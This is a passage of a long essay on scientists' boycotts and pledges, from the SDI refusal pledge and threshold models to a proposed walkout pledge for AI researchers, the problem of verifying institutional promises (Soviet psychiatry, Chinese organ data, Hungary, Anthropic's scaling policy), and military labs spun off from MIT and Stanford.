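In 1983 President Reagan proposed a shield against Soviet missiles. The research programme that followed, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), soon became known as "Star Wars". Two years later its managers were recruiting university scientists. At Cornell, graduate student Lisbeth Gronlund and postdoctoral researcher David Wright responded with a pledge to refuse SDI money. The physicists John Kogut and Michael Weissman started a similar petition at Illinois, and the two groups joined forces.

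The signatories promised "neither to solicit nor accept SDI funds", according to the text reprinted in Thomsen's *The Strategic Defense Initiative* (2018). They made no demand of the programme's managers and named no condition for taking the money again, so this was a standing refusal rather than a conditional boycott. Their audience was Congress, and they were withholding their reputations as much as their labour. James Ionson, who ran the programme's university research, had told a meeting of researchers that academics would add "prestige and credibility" and make Congress more generous. *Star Wars and the debate among physicists*, in Physics Today, recounts that MIT's president, Paul Gray, complained publicly about this remark.

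Refusing could be expensive. Organisers of the pledge to refuse Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) money told a newspaper that some signatories might suffer personally by giving it up (*Scientists vow to spurn 'star wars'*). Many physicists who signed normally took other military grants, and signing publicly could have put those at risk too. Donald Hicks, an undersecretary of defence, told senators that he was not keen to fund outspoken opponents of the department's aims "even for basic research".

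By 13 May 1986, 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students had signed the pledge, including most of the faculty in 59 physics departments, according to Physics Today's *APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize*. The Los Angeles Times' *Scientists’ ‘Star Wars’ Protests Not Likely to Cripple Program* reported that 57% of the faculty in the 20 leading departments had signed, which is remarkable for a pledge that meant giving up money. The share was even higher in some departments, with 53 of 73 physicists signing at Illinois and 42 of 56 at Princeton. A colleague in one of these departments who took the money would have been in the minority, which probably made m larger there than anywhere else.

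The programme still received far more proposals than it could fund. Its spokesman told the Los Angeles Times that in the first months of 1986 the division working with universities had received 3,000 unsolicited proposals and had enough money for a tenth of them. *Strategic Defense Initiative Program* (1986), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, puts that division's budget at $28 million in 1985 and $111 million in 1986, although some of the money went to small businesses and medical research.

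Universities also held only a small share of the contract money. Of the $959 million in 1985 contracts that GAO could sort by type of contractor, educational institutions held $18.6 million, or 1.9%, while businesses held 83%. Most of the work would have continued even if every university scientist in the country had refused the funding. In the model's terms, L, the value of everything the target gets from outside collaborators, was small on the academic side, and replaceability was close to 1.

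The people who signed were often not those the programme most wanted. Ionson said that the vast majority worked in fields of no use to it. He had an interest in saying so, but evidence from the organisers' own campuses gives his claim some support. Physics Today reported in November 1985 that Cornell's director of electrical engineering estimated that between a fifth and a quarter of his faculty had shown interest in contracts. The petition had made less headway among engineers at Illinois than at Cornell. Engineers had more to gain from SDI than theoretical physicists did, so a high rate of signing in one department may show that its members had little to lose by refusing.

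Scientists in government and industrial laboratories had little control over where their funding came from, so a pledge to refuse it might have meant promising to resign. About a dozen of them, including the Nobel laureate Philip Anderson, organised a letter that asked Congress to limit the programme but did not promise to refuse the work.

Physicists' opinions were also more mixed than the petition suggested. A polling firm hired by the Union of Concerned Scientists, which opposed the programme, interviewed 549 randomly chosen members of the American Physical Society. Respondents thought SDI was a step in the wrong direction by 54% to 29%, but favoured basic laboratory research on it by 77% to 21%. A physicist could oppose the weapon and still see nothing wrong with a grant to study lasers. *Scientists and the Ethics of Cold War Weapons Research* (Bridger, 2011) describes how thousands of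 scientists and engineers took SDI contracts, including some who doubted that the system would ever work.

*The SDI Quick Fix Is Fading Fast*, by Scribner, reports that Congress cut SDI's 1987 budget request from $4.8 billion to $3.5 billion. Kogut argued in *Say No to a 'Dumb, Dangerous' Program* that the scientists' campaign had convinced many members of Congress. Scribner gives other reasons, including sobering studies by technical experts and anger at the administration for reinterpreting a treaty that limited missile defences. The Christian Science Monitor's headline on the Senate debate mentioned cost, arms control and feasibility.

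The Senate votes leave it unclear whether the pledge affected funding. On 5 August 1986 the Senate rejected a cut to $3.56 billion by 50 votes to 49, as recorded in Voteview's *99th Congress > Senate > Vote 558* (1986). With a margin that small, 6,500 scientists might well have changed a vote or two. But the Senate's appropriations committee approved just $3.4 billion by 26 to 1, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Senate Committee Cuts ‘Star Wars’ Funding*, which suggests that doubts about the cost extended far beyond the senators most likely to sympathise with the pledge. And $3.5 billion was still about a quarter more than the programme had received the year before.

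Scientists probably influenced Congress, but much of their contribution was argument, and they could have testified that the shield wouldn't work while still taking the money. Refusing it may have made them more believable, since people rarely turn down grants for show. Nobody has found a way to measure how much difference this made.

### How one missing person can stop a boycott

The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) why the number of people who favor an action is a poor guide to whether the group will take it. His example was a riot, but the same reasoning applies to a boycott. Suppose each of 100 researchers has a threshold, the number of colleagues who must already be refusing before she will refuse too. One has a threshold of 0 and refuses regardless. The others have thresholds of 1, 2, and so on up to 99. The first researcher's refusal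 leads the second to refuse, and their two refusals lead the third to refuse, until eventually all 100 refuse.

If the researcher whose threshold is 1 is replaced by someone whose threshold is 2, the boycott ends with one participant. The first researcher still refuses, but nobody else will join a single colleague. The original group differs by only one person and would give almost the same answers in a survey of opinions, yet all its members join the boycott.

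The same chain can run backwards. Suppose all 100 are refusing, and the researcher with a threshold of 50 accepts an irresistible job offer from the target. The researcher with a threshold of 99 now sees only 98 colleagues refusing, so she goes back to work. That leaves too few for the one with a threshold of 98, and the departures continue until only 50 people remain, so a single defection has halved the boycott. In practice people can't see each other's choices so clearly, which may slow a collapse but also allows rumours of cheating to start one. Signatories of the Elsevier boycott had no easy way to know that most of their fellow signatories who were still publishing papers had kept their word.

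A threshold pledge deals with the missing person by letting people commit before anyone acts. Members of the group that stalled at one participant could sign a promise to refuse that takes effect only when 60 have signed. Everyone with a threshold of 59 or less can sign safely, because if the promise takes effect, at least 59 others will also be refusing. Exactly 60 people have thresholds that low, so the pledge takes effect, and the remaining 40 then join one after another as in the original chain. If only 59 had signed, none of them would have lost anything.

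The pledge can also reduce Olson's problem, though less reliably. In an ordinary petition, t is tiny because no single signature matters much. When a threshold pledge has 59 of the 60 signatures it needs, the next one decides whether there will be a boycott. But people who expect the pledge to reach 60 without them still have a reason not to sign, and signing doesn't oblige anyone to keep the promise later. If a quarter of the 60 broke their word, 45 would be left, and those who had signed only because they expected 59 others to take part might leave too.

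### A threshold pledge for AI researchers

In May 2026 a proposal posted online, *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, applied this idea to the companies building the most capable AI. It drew partly on synthetic biologists' moratorium on mirror life. Its author suspected that many researchers at these companies are worried but feel powerless alone. If so, they lack assurance that others would act with them, which is the problem a threshold pledge is best suited to solve.

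Under the plan, organisers would first survey employees of the leading laboratories to learn whether they would publicly sign some version of the pledge, and what stops those who wouldn't. If enough were willing, the organisers would then build a secure website to collect signatures. Each signatory would promise to stop working on advancing AI models for at least K months if at least N employees from each of the laboratories signed. The plan doesn't specify either number. Signatories could keep the promise by taking a sabbatical or unpaid leave, walking out against company policy, or turning up and agreeing to work only on safety.

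The website would keep the names secret until the pledge took effect, but publish a running count for each laboratory under a disguised label, such as 27 at "Org. A" and 98 at "Org. B". Researchers could then see how many others had signed, and prepare for a walkout as the numbers approached the threshold. The author thinks the counts would be more persuasive than another open letter even if the threshold were never reached, because they would show how many people were prepared to make a sacrifice.

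The provisional list has seven laboratories: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta AI, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Requiring N signatures at each one reassures people who fear that a rival would race ahead while they stayed at home, but it also lets the most reluctant workforce block the plan. If each laboratory had an independent 80% chance of reaching the threshold, all seven would reach it only about 21% of the time. The chances would not be fully independent, since a frightening accident could increase signatures at every laboratory at once. Still, the author asks whether the plan could work without the Chinese laboratories, whose staff may face closer government scrutiny and consequences beyond losing a job.

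The organisers must confirm that a signatory works at a given laboratory, but nobody has found a way to do this without alerting the employer or creating a list that could leak. The obvious check is to send a message to a work email address, but the employer can monitor it, and the author doubts that any method of confirming such an address is free of risk. If the organisers checked less strictly, outsiders could sign and make the counts worthless. The survey has the same problem and would probably also need approval from a research ethics board, for which the organisers would have to find a university or similar partner.

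Signatories may also back out because they could lose their jobs, and some don't have the savings to go months without pay. Foreign staff on H-1B visas, a common American work permit, would have 60 days to find a new sponsor if they were dismissed. This could affect many people. By one estimate, about two-thirds of the top AI researchers in the United States were educated abroad, although some of them now have citizenship or permanent residence. A pledge that takes effect only once 500 colleagues have signed may make dismissal less likely, but it does little for researchers on these visas because they would still have only 60 days if they were dismissed.

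The pledge also has a weakness that better software can't fix. Under the proposal, people could revoke their signatures if their circumstances changed, which is fair to someone who has just had a child or moved to another company. But every signatory could see from the published counts when the walkout was getting close. Those who had signed because it seemed unlikely to happen could then withdraw, and the count might stay just below the threshold indefinitely. Organisers could prevent this by barring withdrawals once the count came within, say, a tenth of the target, but that would deter some people from signing in the first place.

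The condition determines only when the walkout starts. The walkout ends after a fixed number of months whatever the companies do, so a director could not get the staff back sooner by making concessions. It is meant to slow development for a while and draw governments' attention, which makes it more like a short strike than the KAIST boycott. Whether companies would feel the loss depends on researchers' bargaining power. One reader replied that progress may depend more on computing and data than on people. The author thought that a walkout would still slow progress, but that the chance to have a major effect might be disappearing.

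The author expects some benefit even if a pledge fails, because a shortage of signatures could show governments that the industry can't be left to regulate itself. But officials could just as easily conclude that the people closest to the technology aren't very worried. A low count would be hard to interpret, since some scientists would not sign because they saw no danger and others because they feared for their visas.

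### The price of the last few

Threshold pledges help scientists who would rather refuse alongside others than collaborate. They don't change the minds of those who would rather collaborate whatever others do, and they can make collaborating more attractive. As more scientists refuse, the boycott's target has fewer to choose from and more reason to reward those who are still willing to work with it.

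The missile defence money shows how quickly this happens. The programme received 3,000 proposals and had funds for 300, so an applicant had a one-in-ten chance. If half the applicants had withdrawn on principle, the rest would have had a one-in-five chance. Even if nine-tenths had withdrawn, the programme could still have awarded all 300 grants by funding every remaining proposal, though the science would have been weaker.

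The reward for breaking a boycott would be pay, promotion and, for AI researchers, a larger share of the computing power. Suppose a researcher joins a walkout once 40 of her 100 colleagues have left, because the respect she gains is worth 5 to her and the lost salary only 4. By the time 90 have left, her employer offers twice as much to bring her back, so refusing now costs her 8. The respect may also have grown, but she returns unless it is worth more than 8. In Granovetter's simple chain, nobody who joins drops out because too many others have joined. A real boycott could stop growing well before everyone joins, once the bonus for staying matters more to the next person than the embarrassment of not joining.

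Institutions can profit from other people's scruples in the same way. Around 1970, protests against the Vietnam War had made weapons research awkward at MIT and Harvard, and Asa Knowles, the president of Northeastern University in Boston, sought the work for his own university. According to Bridger, Knowles told an audience that included Dow Chemical and Du Pont that firms hiring his students could avoid "many of the extremist attitudes" found elsewhere. Northeastern's research contracts grew dramatically over the following decade. By the mid-1980s, at least half of its physicists had signed the pledge to refuse missile defence money, so another institution could now take the work they turned down.

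## Can outsiders check that an institution has kept its promise?

Researchers who keep up a boycott must eventually decide whether the target has done what they asked. If outsiders can't tell, an institution that values its project does best to make the promise and carry on anyway. After KAIST gave its assurance about autonomous weapons, outsiders had little more than the president's word. Outsiders tried harder to check in three longer disputes, over psychiatric hospitals in the Soviet Union, organ transplants in China and university boards in Hungary. Their best evidence came from living patients in the Soviet case, official statistics in the Chinese case and published laws in the Hungarian case.

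### Soviet prisoners and patients

A demand to free a named person is among the easiest to check. In 1978 Soviet courts gave long sentences to two human rights campaigners, the physicist Yuri Orlov and the computer specialist Anatoly Shcharansky. Many American scientists then refused exchanges with the Soviet Union until it freed both men. Both reached the West in 1986, where anyone could meet them and the Soviet government could not quietly imprison them again. Governments had negotiated their release, so the scientists' boycott may have contributed little. The demand also covered only people whose names the scientists knew, and the authorities could have met it in full while arresting others.

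Opponents of political psychiatry had a harder job. Soviet psychiatrists were declaring dissidents insane, often diagnosing them with "sluggish schizophrenia", a condition defined by the leading psychiatrist Andrei Snezhnevsky. *Politicization of psychiatry and the improvement of ethical standards in the 1970s* describes the diagnosis as central to the repression because it gave the authorities grounds for confining people. According to *Mr Sluggish Schizophrenia* (van Voren, 2021), psychiatrists forced thousands of dissenters into hospital.

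Psychiatrists outside the Soviet Union responded in 1977 with the Declaration of Hawaii, an ethical code that forbids psychiatrists to use their profession to maltreat anyone. But a psychiatrist could endorse the code and go on as before, since nobody had to show that a patient was ill. Expulsion from the World Psychiatric Association (WPA), a federation of national societies, was a more serious threat. The Soviet society left in 1983 before the other members could vote to expel it. *Ending political abuse of psychiatry* recounts how it returned in 1989, subject to conditions.

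For most of that time, outsiders could not establish what was happening to individual patients. A small group of officially favoured psychiatrists monopolised contact with foreigners, van Voren writes, so a visiting colleague would have heard about the patients from the people accused of abusing them. Western campaigners, including the political scientist Peter Reddaway, relied heavily on smuggled documents. Reddaway played a key role in starting the campaign, according to van Voren's *Peter Reddaway, PhD* (2025). Even good documents could be disputed, because a dissident can also be ill and honest psychiatrists sometimes disagree about a diagnosis.

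American psychiatrists got more direct evidence in early 1989, when the Soviet government let them interview people whom its doctors had committed, including some who had since gone home. The Americans concluded that several had no mental illness. An interview lets a second doctor form an independent judgement instead of relying on the first doctor's case history. This kind of inspection works only if the visitors choose whom to see, since a host could otherwise present only patients who were plainly ill.

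At the WPA's congress that October, Soviet delegates acknowledged that psychiatrists had committed abuses for political reasons. The association readmitted their society but could still investigate and suspend it if the abuse continued. This was better than checking only once, at readmission, because hospitals might have started admitting dissidents again once foreigners lost interest.

By the time of the visit, Mikhail Gorbachev's government had already begun releasing political prisoners and wanted better relations with the West, so the psychiatrists were probably confirming a change more than forcing one. An institution with something to hide will usually keep inspectors out. Refusal is some evidence of a broken promise, since an innocent institution could clear its name by letting inspectors in, but the evidence is weaker when inspection could harm an innocent institution too. An AI company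 may refuse because it is breaking a promise or because it has valuable secrets.

Readmission also left open who should answer for the abuse. In April 2021 the WPA used its website to congratulate Anatoly Smulevich on his 90th birthday and praise his work. Van Voren identifies him as one of the main researchers behind the diagnosis of sluggish schizophrenia.

### Organ transplants in China

In 2011 the American bioethicist Arthur Caplan and several transplant doctors called in *The Lancet* for a boycott of Chinese transplant research. They argued that prisoners awaiting execution cannot freely consent to donate organs. Journals and conferences should therefore refuse papers, and researchers should refuse joint work, unless somebody could verify that the organs had not come from executed prisoners. A Chinese surgeon with properly documented donors could meet this condition even if other surgeons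 did not, as a single journal could in the Public Library of Science boycott.

The rule depended on editors asking for the documents. Wendy Rogers and colleagues showed in a 2019 review that editors mostly hadn't. The great majority of the papers they examined did not say whether any organs came from executed prisoners, and hardly any reported that the donors had consented. Most did report approval from an ethics committee, which could reassure an editor but did not establish where the organs came from. Some researchers had stated that they used no prisoners' organs, although the transplants took place before 2010, when China had no national system of voluntary donation.

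Chinese officials could say they had met the boycotters' demand once they had announced that, from 1 January 2015, voluntary donors who died in hospital would be the only source of organs. Robertson, Hinde and Lavee tested this claim in *Analysis of official deceased organ donation data* (2019). They compared official figures from the national organ allocation system with those from the Red Cross, the provinces and individual hospitals, and looked for signs of fabrication.

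The national totals followed a simple quadratic formula almost exactly. In a quadratic series, each increase exceeds the previous one by the same amount. Totals of 100, 400, 900 and 1,600, for example, rise by 300, 500 and 700. Real donations depend on strokes, road accidents and families' decisions. If a country averages 5,000 donors a year and each donation is independent of the others, chance alone will typically move the total up or down by about √5,000, or 71. New hospitals and publicity campaigns will usually move it further. Totals that stay much closer to a curve than chance would allow look as though someone calculated them.

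Robertson and colleagues also found contradictions in the provincial data and concluded that officials had systematically falsified the figures. They thought that some donations were truly voluntary, but that the system counted some nonvoluntary donors as voluntary.

Chinese officials deny that hospitals still use prisoners' organs, and some researchers treat the reform as complete. *The general public new views on deceased organ donation in China*, for example, describes donation after death as the only source of organs since 2015. A critic could also question the analysts' neutrality, because Lavee had helped write the 2011 call for a boycott and Robertson was a research fellow at the Victims of Communism Memorial Foundation. But anyone can repeat their calculation with the same figures, so these ties matter less than they would for an eyewitness report.

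A more serious limitation is that false totals do not show where the organs came from. Officials might invent figures to hide the use of prisoners, or to claim that they had met a growth target. Realistic figures would not prove that the reform had worked, either. Anyone who has read the analysis now knows to add random variation to a forged series, so the test will probably be less effective next time.

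Better evidence would connect each organ to a donor through a consent form, a hospital record of the death and an interview with the family. Inspectors would need to choose the cases themselves and arrive with little notice. Even then, they could not check the records by interviewing the donors, as the psychiatrists in Moscow could with patients.

### Hungary's written conditions

Hungary's case involved a sanction by a funder rather than a boycott by researchers, but its conditions were unusually easy to inspect. Viktor Orbán's government had transferred most state universities to public-interest trusts, some of which had politicians on their boards. The European Union feared that board members could steer public money towards their friends, so in December 2022 it barred new EU grants to the trusts and the universities they ran. As part of the same wider dispute, it also froze about €6.3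 billion in regional development funds.

The universities lost normal access to new money from Erasmus+, which pays for student exchanges, and from the research programme Horizon Europe. Népszava's *Ismét elérhető lehet Magyarország számára az Erasmus+ és a Horizont Európa* (2026) dates the loss from 2023. To restore access, Hungary had to change its rules on conflicts of interest and satisfy the European Commission, which would then make a proposal to the member states. Ministers gave up their seats on the boards in 2023, and parliament later amended the law, but the Commission decided that the changes still left room for conflicts of interest. It might have accepted a spoken assurance at this point, but because the disagreement concerned a published law, lawyers on both sides could point to the missing words.

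On 9 September 2026, under a new prime minister, Péter Magyar, Hungary notified the Commission of further reforms. Two weeks later, after assessing the reforms and how Hungary was carrying them out, the Commission proposed ending the restrictions (The Brussels Times' *EU considers restoring €4.2b funding as Hungary claims rule of law progress* (2026)). Népszava reports that the Commission gave particular weight to Hungary's decision to join the European Public Prosecutor's Office, which investigates fraud against the EU budget, and to new rules on procurement and company ownership. By 13 October the member states had agreed. Xinhua's *Hungary regains access to 4.2 bln euros in EU funds* (2026) reports that Hungary had amended more than 100 laws, and that its universities could rejoin both programmes in spring 2027 once the necessary agreements were in place.

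The change of government explains this timing better than the sanction does, because the Orbán government had endured the same restrictions for more than three years. The frozen money may have helped its opponents, but the reform laws are evidence only of compliance, at least on paper. Outsiders can confirm that a law keeps ministers off a board, but to find out whether the board has stopped favouring a minister's friends, they need its minutes, its contracts and probably a prosecutor. Joining the prosecutor's office may therefore matter more than the rules about board seats.

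The universities could not meet the conditions themselves because only parliament could change the law. Six of them asked the EU's General Court to annul the ban and lost on 30 September, according to *Το ΓΔΕΕ επικυρώνει πάγωμα ευρωπαϊκών κονδυλίων για ουγγρικά πανεπιστήμια* (Κωστάκη, 2026). Less than two weeks later, the member states lifted the ban anyway. Clear conditions had made compliance easier to judge but did not shorten the wait for students who had wanted to study abroad in 2023.

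### Six demands on an AI institution

Demands on an AI laboratory differ in the same way. The table lists six, from the easiest to check to the hardest.

| Demand | Evidence that would settle it | How a target could still evade it |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel a contract | A termination notice that the other party confirms | Sign a similar contract through a subsidiary or subcontractor |
| Publish a policy | The published text | Ignore the policy or rewrite it |
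| Admit outside evaluators | The evaluators' own account of what they could see | Keep the most important systems out of their reach |
| Stay below a compute limit | Chip counts, power use and records of training runs | Use undeclared chips |
| Keep "meaningful human control" | Software, operating rules and records of real decisions | Leave a person in place who approves everything |
| Do not pursue a line of research | Code, computing records and private interviews with staff | Give the work another name |

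Outsiders can easily check whether a university has ended a contract, because the other party also knows. If a university claims to have cancelled its work for an arms company, the company can contradict it. If the customer is a government, it may have to publish its spending. Secret contracts are an exception. Boycotters would also need to ask about staff and equipment, since a laboratory can end a contract and continue the project with its own money.

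Outsiders can quickly confirm that a company has published a safety policy, but finding out what the policy has changed takes much longer. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, publishes a list of safety goals called the Frontier Safety Roadmap. One goal was to build an internal system that could find ways around the company's safeguards against chemical and biological weapons at least as well as all the outsiders the company pays to do this. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* lists the goal as completed on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. The company explains how it made the comparison, which is more than many institutions would do, but it set the goal, ran the test and judged the result itself.

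Outside evaluators can replace some of this self-assessment. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had proposed that AI companies take in "embedded evaluators with employee-like access", and writes in a November 2026 essay that Anthropic has begun working with some (Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). Their presence is easy to confirm because they can attest to it themselves. Its value depends on whether they can examine unreleased models and training runs in progress and publish criticism that the company dislikes, much as the value of a visit by outside psychiatrists depends on whether they can choose the patients.

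The choice of reviewers also matters. When Anthropic introduced its Risk Reports, which assess the dangers of its models, it promised to appoint outside reviewers with few conflicts of interest, but only if two conditions were met. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research group GovAI, the model had to be "highly capable", a very demanding standard, and the company had to have removed a significant amount from the published report. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to be independent of its investors, the power to request a review and to approve the company's choice of reviewers (Anthropic (2026)). This makes it harder for managers to pick a lenient reviewer, although the trust is still part of Anthropic's own governance.

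A limit on computing power is harder to verify, but it can be stated as a number. The total computation in a training run is roughly the number of chips multiplied by the useful operations each performs per second and by the running time. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. In 30 days, or about 2.6 million seconds, they can perform about 10²⁵ operations. A run of 10²⁶ would take them ten months. An inspector who counts the chips and returns every three months could therefore be fairly sure, without reading any of the company's code, that nobody had completed such a run there between visits.

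An inspector would need to know about every data centre the company used, including rented ones. Chips could record their own activity, but much of the technology for doing this securely is unfinished. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) accept that many ideal solutions are not yet feasible and argue that greater access, such as physical inspection of data centres, can often take their place. Their proposals are for governments. Professors can't compel a company to let them into a data centre, but they can make entry by a trusted inspector a condition of ending a boycott.

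*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which draws on published research and 18 expert interviews, combines six largely independent layers of verification. These include security features built into chips, separate devices that monitor the chips, and methods that depend on people, such as whistle-blower programmes. If each layer had a 30% chance of detecting a violation, and the chances were fully independent, at least one would detect it with probability 1 − 0.7⁶, or about 88%. If one trick could defeat all six, such as training the model at a secret site with a few loyal staff, the chance might be no better than 30%. The report warns that it is largely unclear how to combine methods without creating new weaknesses.

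Even perfect measurement of computation would show only that the company had stayed below the limit. As training methods improve, developers can build a more dangerous system with the same computation, so a limit that seems strict when a boycott ends may later permit what the boycotters feared.

"Meaningful human control" has no natural unit to count, so before anyone could verify it, the two sides would have to agree on what the person in control must know, how long they must have to decide, and whether they must be able to stop an attack once it has begun. If a system proposes 100 targets an hour to one operator, the operator has an average of 36 seconds for each. Records showing that the operator approved every target within five seconds would be strong evidence that the control was nominal, but slower decisions would not prove that it was meaningful, because the operator may have had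 no independent information. Inspectors would have to watch exercises, question operators and examine the software, which an army is unlikely to let foreign academics do. They would also have to return after updates, since a small change to the code could remove the need for approval.

A promise not to pursue a line of research is hard to check, because outsiders have to establish that the research isn't happening. They can search code, computing records and internal messages, but they may miss the relevant files. It can also be unclear which research the promise covers. An experiment on how well an AI system designs other AI systems could be a safety test or a step towards automating the laboratory, and the code might be identical.

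Anthropic's attempt to define automated AI research shows how hard such promises are to check. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, sets a threshold that AI would cross if a model could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI plausibly doubled the pace of progress. If a normal year brought three times as much computing power and training methods three times as efficient, the combined gain would be 9-fold. Doubling the pace would mean fitting two such years into one, for a gain of 9 × 9 = 81-fold. An outsider would have to measure that gain, estimate what it would have been without AI's help and rule out other causes, such as hiring. Researchers inside the company could easily disagree about all three.

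Under the same policy, Anthropic plans to keep central records of all its critical development work and use AI to search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour. An evaluator with full access to these records could check a promise about research much more thoroughly than any visitor to a laboratory could in the past. The company would still control what went into the records, so the evaluator would want to compare them with the computing records and speak to staff in private.

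### A promise withdrawn

An institution can also make a promise in good faith and later withdraw it. Outsiders can follow one example from beginning to end in Anthropic's policy documents.

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, dated 19 September 2023, sorted AI models into safety levels, with stricter safeguards for more dangerous models (Anthropic, 2023). Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to make them safe at the required level. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's interest in such policies, called this promise perhaps the "most notable aspect" of the policy.

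Anthropic also promised procedures to ensure "verifiable compliance", but much of the evidence would come from its own tests. A year later it reviewed its record and listed several lapses on its policy page. It had finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, which could make the model look less dangerous than it was. The company judged that the lapses posed minimal risk. It deserves credit for publishing them, but outsiders learned of them through a voluntary review and disclosure.

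The promise also had an escape clause. Williams and Freund explain that the first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, let the company lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of the danger thresholds without equivalent protection, a much more likely event in a competitive industry.

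In May 2025 Anthropic amended a footnote in its policy so that its next security standard no longer had to protect models against sophisticated insiders. That month it also began applying that level of safeguards to some of its models. It still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate protection (Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025)).

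By early 2026 the company had trouble telling whether its models had reached the next threshold. On 10 February it announced that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet fully automate the work of a junior researcher, but that this ability was becoming harder to rule out and the assessment was more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later it replaced the policy and dropped the commitment to pause.

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for changing its policy. Its tests could not show clearly when a model had become dangerous enough to justify action by the whole industry. Governments had become more interested in growth and competition than in safety. And one company might be unable to achieve alone the safeguards it expected more powerful models to need. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It argues that if a careful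 developer paused alone, less careful ones would set the pace.

Williams and Freund found this argument more persuasive than they had expected. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they pointed out that the old rule gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold. They preferred that Anthropic state its limits honestly rather than make a promise it would not keep. But they also thought that dropping the commitment made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because it could now do so without openly breaking its word.

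People still disagree about how firm the promise had been. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy. He accepted that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", and that Anthropic was responsible for this. On the forum LessWrong, one reader replied to a copy of the piece that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy did bind the company. Both accounts can be true, because the written policy allowed revision and the staff who described it in conversation apparently left that out.

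If researchers had boycotted Anthropic in 2023 and ended the boycott in return for this pledge, they would have had what they asked for until 24 February 2026. They would have learned of its withdrawal at once, because the company announced the change and keeps the old versions online. This makes a published policy much easier to check than a private assurance. The researchers would then have had to organise the boycott again, with signatories who had since changed jobs, started collaborations or accepted Anthropic's reasons.

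The version that took effect in July 2026 was still the latest on Anthropic's policy page on 2 December. In it, the company says of its recommendations for the industry that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It does make some commitments that apply if it can be confident that the other relevant developers are doing the same. These resemble a threshold pledge between companies, and they make verification even more important because Anthropic would have to check its rivals' conduct before its own promise took effect.

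Anthropic can still pause if it chooses, as it made explicit in April. On 30 November it announced a six-week delay to its latest frontier model to strengthen the safeguards, and Amodei said the delay could last longer if he was not satisfied with progress by January (Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The delay applies to general release, according to Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Anyone can check whether the model goes on sale before the six weeks are up. But to find out whether Anthropic's own staff are using it in the meantime, perhaps to help build its successor, outsiders would need an insider who is free to report it.

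## Does the research stop, or does it move elsewhere?

An institution can keep its promise to stop the research while others carry it on. That may satisfy boycotters who only want to avoid complicity, but those who fear the research itself also have to track the staff, contracts and money that the institution lets go. If the institution drops an amount of work W and others take up a share d of it, the total falls by only (1 − d)W. For example, if a laboratory gives up ten projects and its rivals adopt nine of them, the total falls by one project.

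For American military research, d has usually been close to 1, but for a few dangerous experiments in biology it has been close to 0, at least for a while.

### Two laboratories that left their universities

In the late 1960s MIT's Instrumentation Laboratory employed more than 2,000 people. About half worked on NASA contracts, chiefly for the Apollo Moon landings, while others designed guidance for the Navy's Poseidon missile, which could carry several warheads. On 4 March 1969 students and faculty stopped research to protest against military work on campus, and in April a group of them demanded a moratorium on all weapons research. According to the laboratory's own history, *Draper at 25* (Morgan, O'Connor and Hoag, 1998), many activists wanted MIT to keep the laboratory but have it stop or limit its weapons work, or turn to peaceful research.

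MIT's president, Howard Johnson, rejected the moratorium and appointed a panel. That autumn the university adopted a compromise that barred new work on designing weapons for operational use but allowed more general research with defence applications. A committee, soon nicknamed the "Morals Committee", reviewed the laboratory's proposals, and its doubts delayed a bid to design the guidance system for the new Trident missile. In May 1970 Johnson announced that the laboratory's programmes did not fit the policy and that MIT would give up the laboratory. MIT kept Lincoln Laboratory, its other large military research centre, because its programmes complied.

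MIT's Instrumentation Laboratory, renamed after its founder, Charles Stark Draper, became an independent non-profit company on 1 July 1973. The Pentagon's research director helped arrange the separation, and all the government contracts moved to the new company. Trident entered service in 1979 with Draper's guidance system. The company also kept its ties to MIT. Wiltshire's *Draper Lab Retains MIT Connection* found that a third of Draper's directors had ties to the university and that more than 300 MIT students had worked, studied or done research there in a single year.

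Draper still does this work. A Navy notice, *TRIDENT II (D5) GUIDANCE AND REENTRY SYSTEMS*, names it as the sole prime contractor for the current Trident missile's guidance system. AFCEA's *Navy Contracts Weapon Guidance Systems* reports an award of nearly $2.2 billion to maintain that system and help develop its successor. Defense Daily reports another award, drawing on 2026 funds, for work that is expected to finish in September 2028.

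MIT dropped the research, but the amount done did not visibly fall. The protesters should have been helped by how hard the engineers were to replace, but most of the engineers did not want to stop, and the Pentagon could follow them to a new employer. Draper called the panel's investigation an "inquisition". According to Morgan and colleagues, independence also let the laboratory make decisions faster and cost the government less. MIT had lost its only means of restraining the work, because a university committee has no power over another company's bids.

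Stanford came closer to keeping some control. It had founded the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) in 1946 to do contract research, and by 1969 the institute held $28.7 million in military contracts, compared with the university's $16.4 million. Some of its research concerned chemical weapons and counterinsurgency. *The Cold War and American Science* (Leslie, 1993) reports that most members of a committee of faculty and students recommended selling the institute to itself under covenants forbidding "morally offensive" research. A minority wanted the university to take control and redirect the work, arguing that a sale would not address the main problem.

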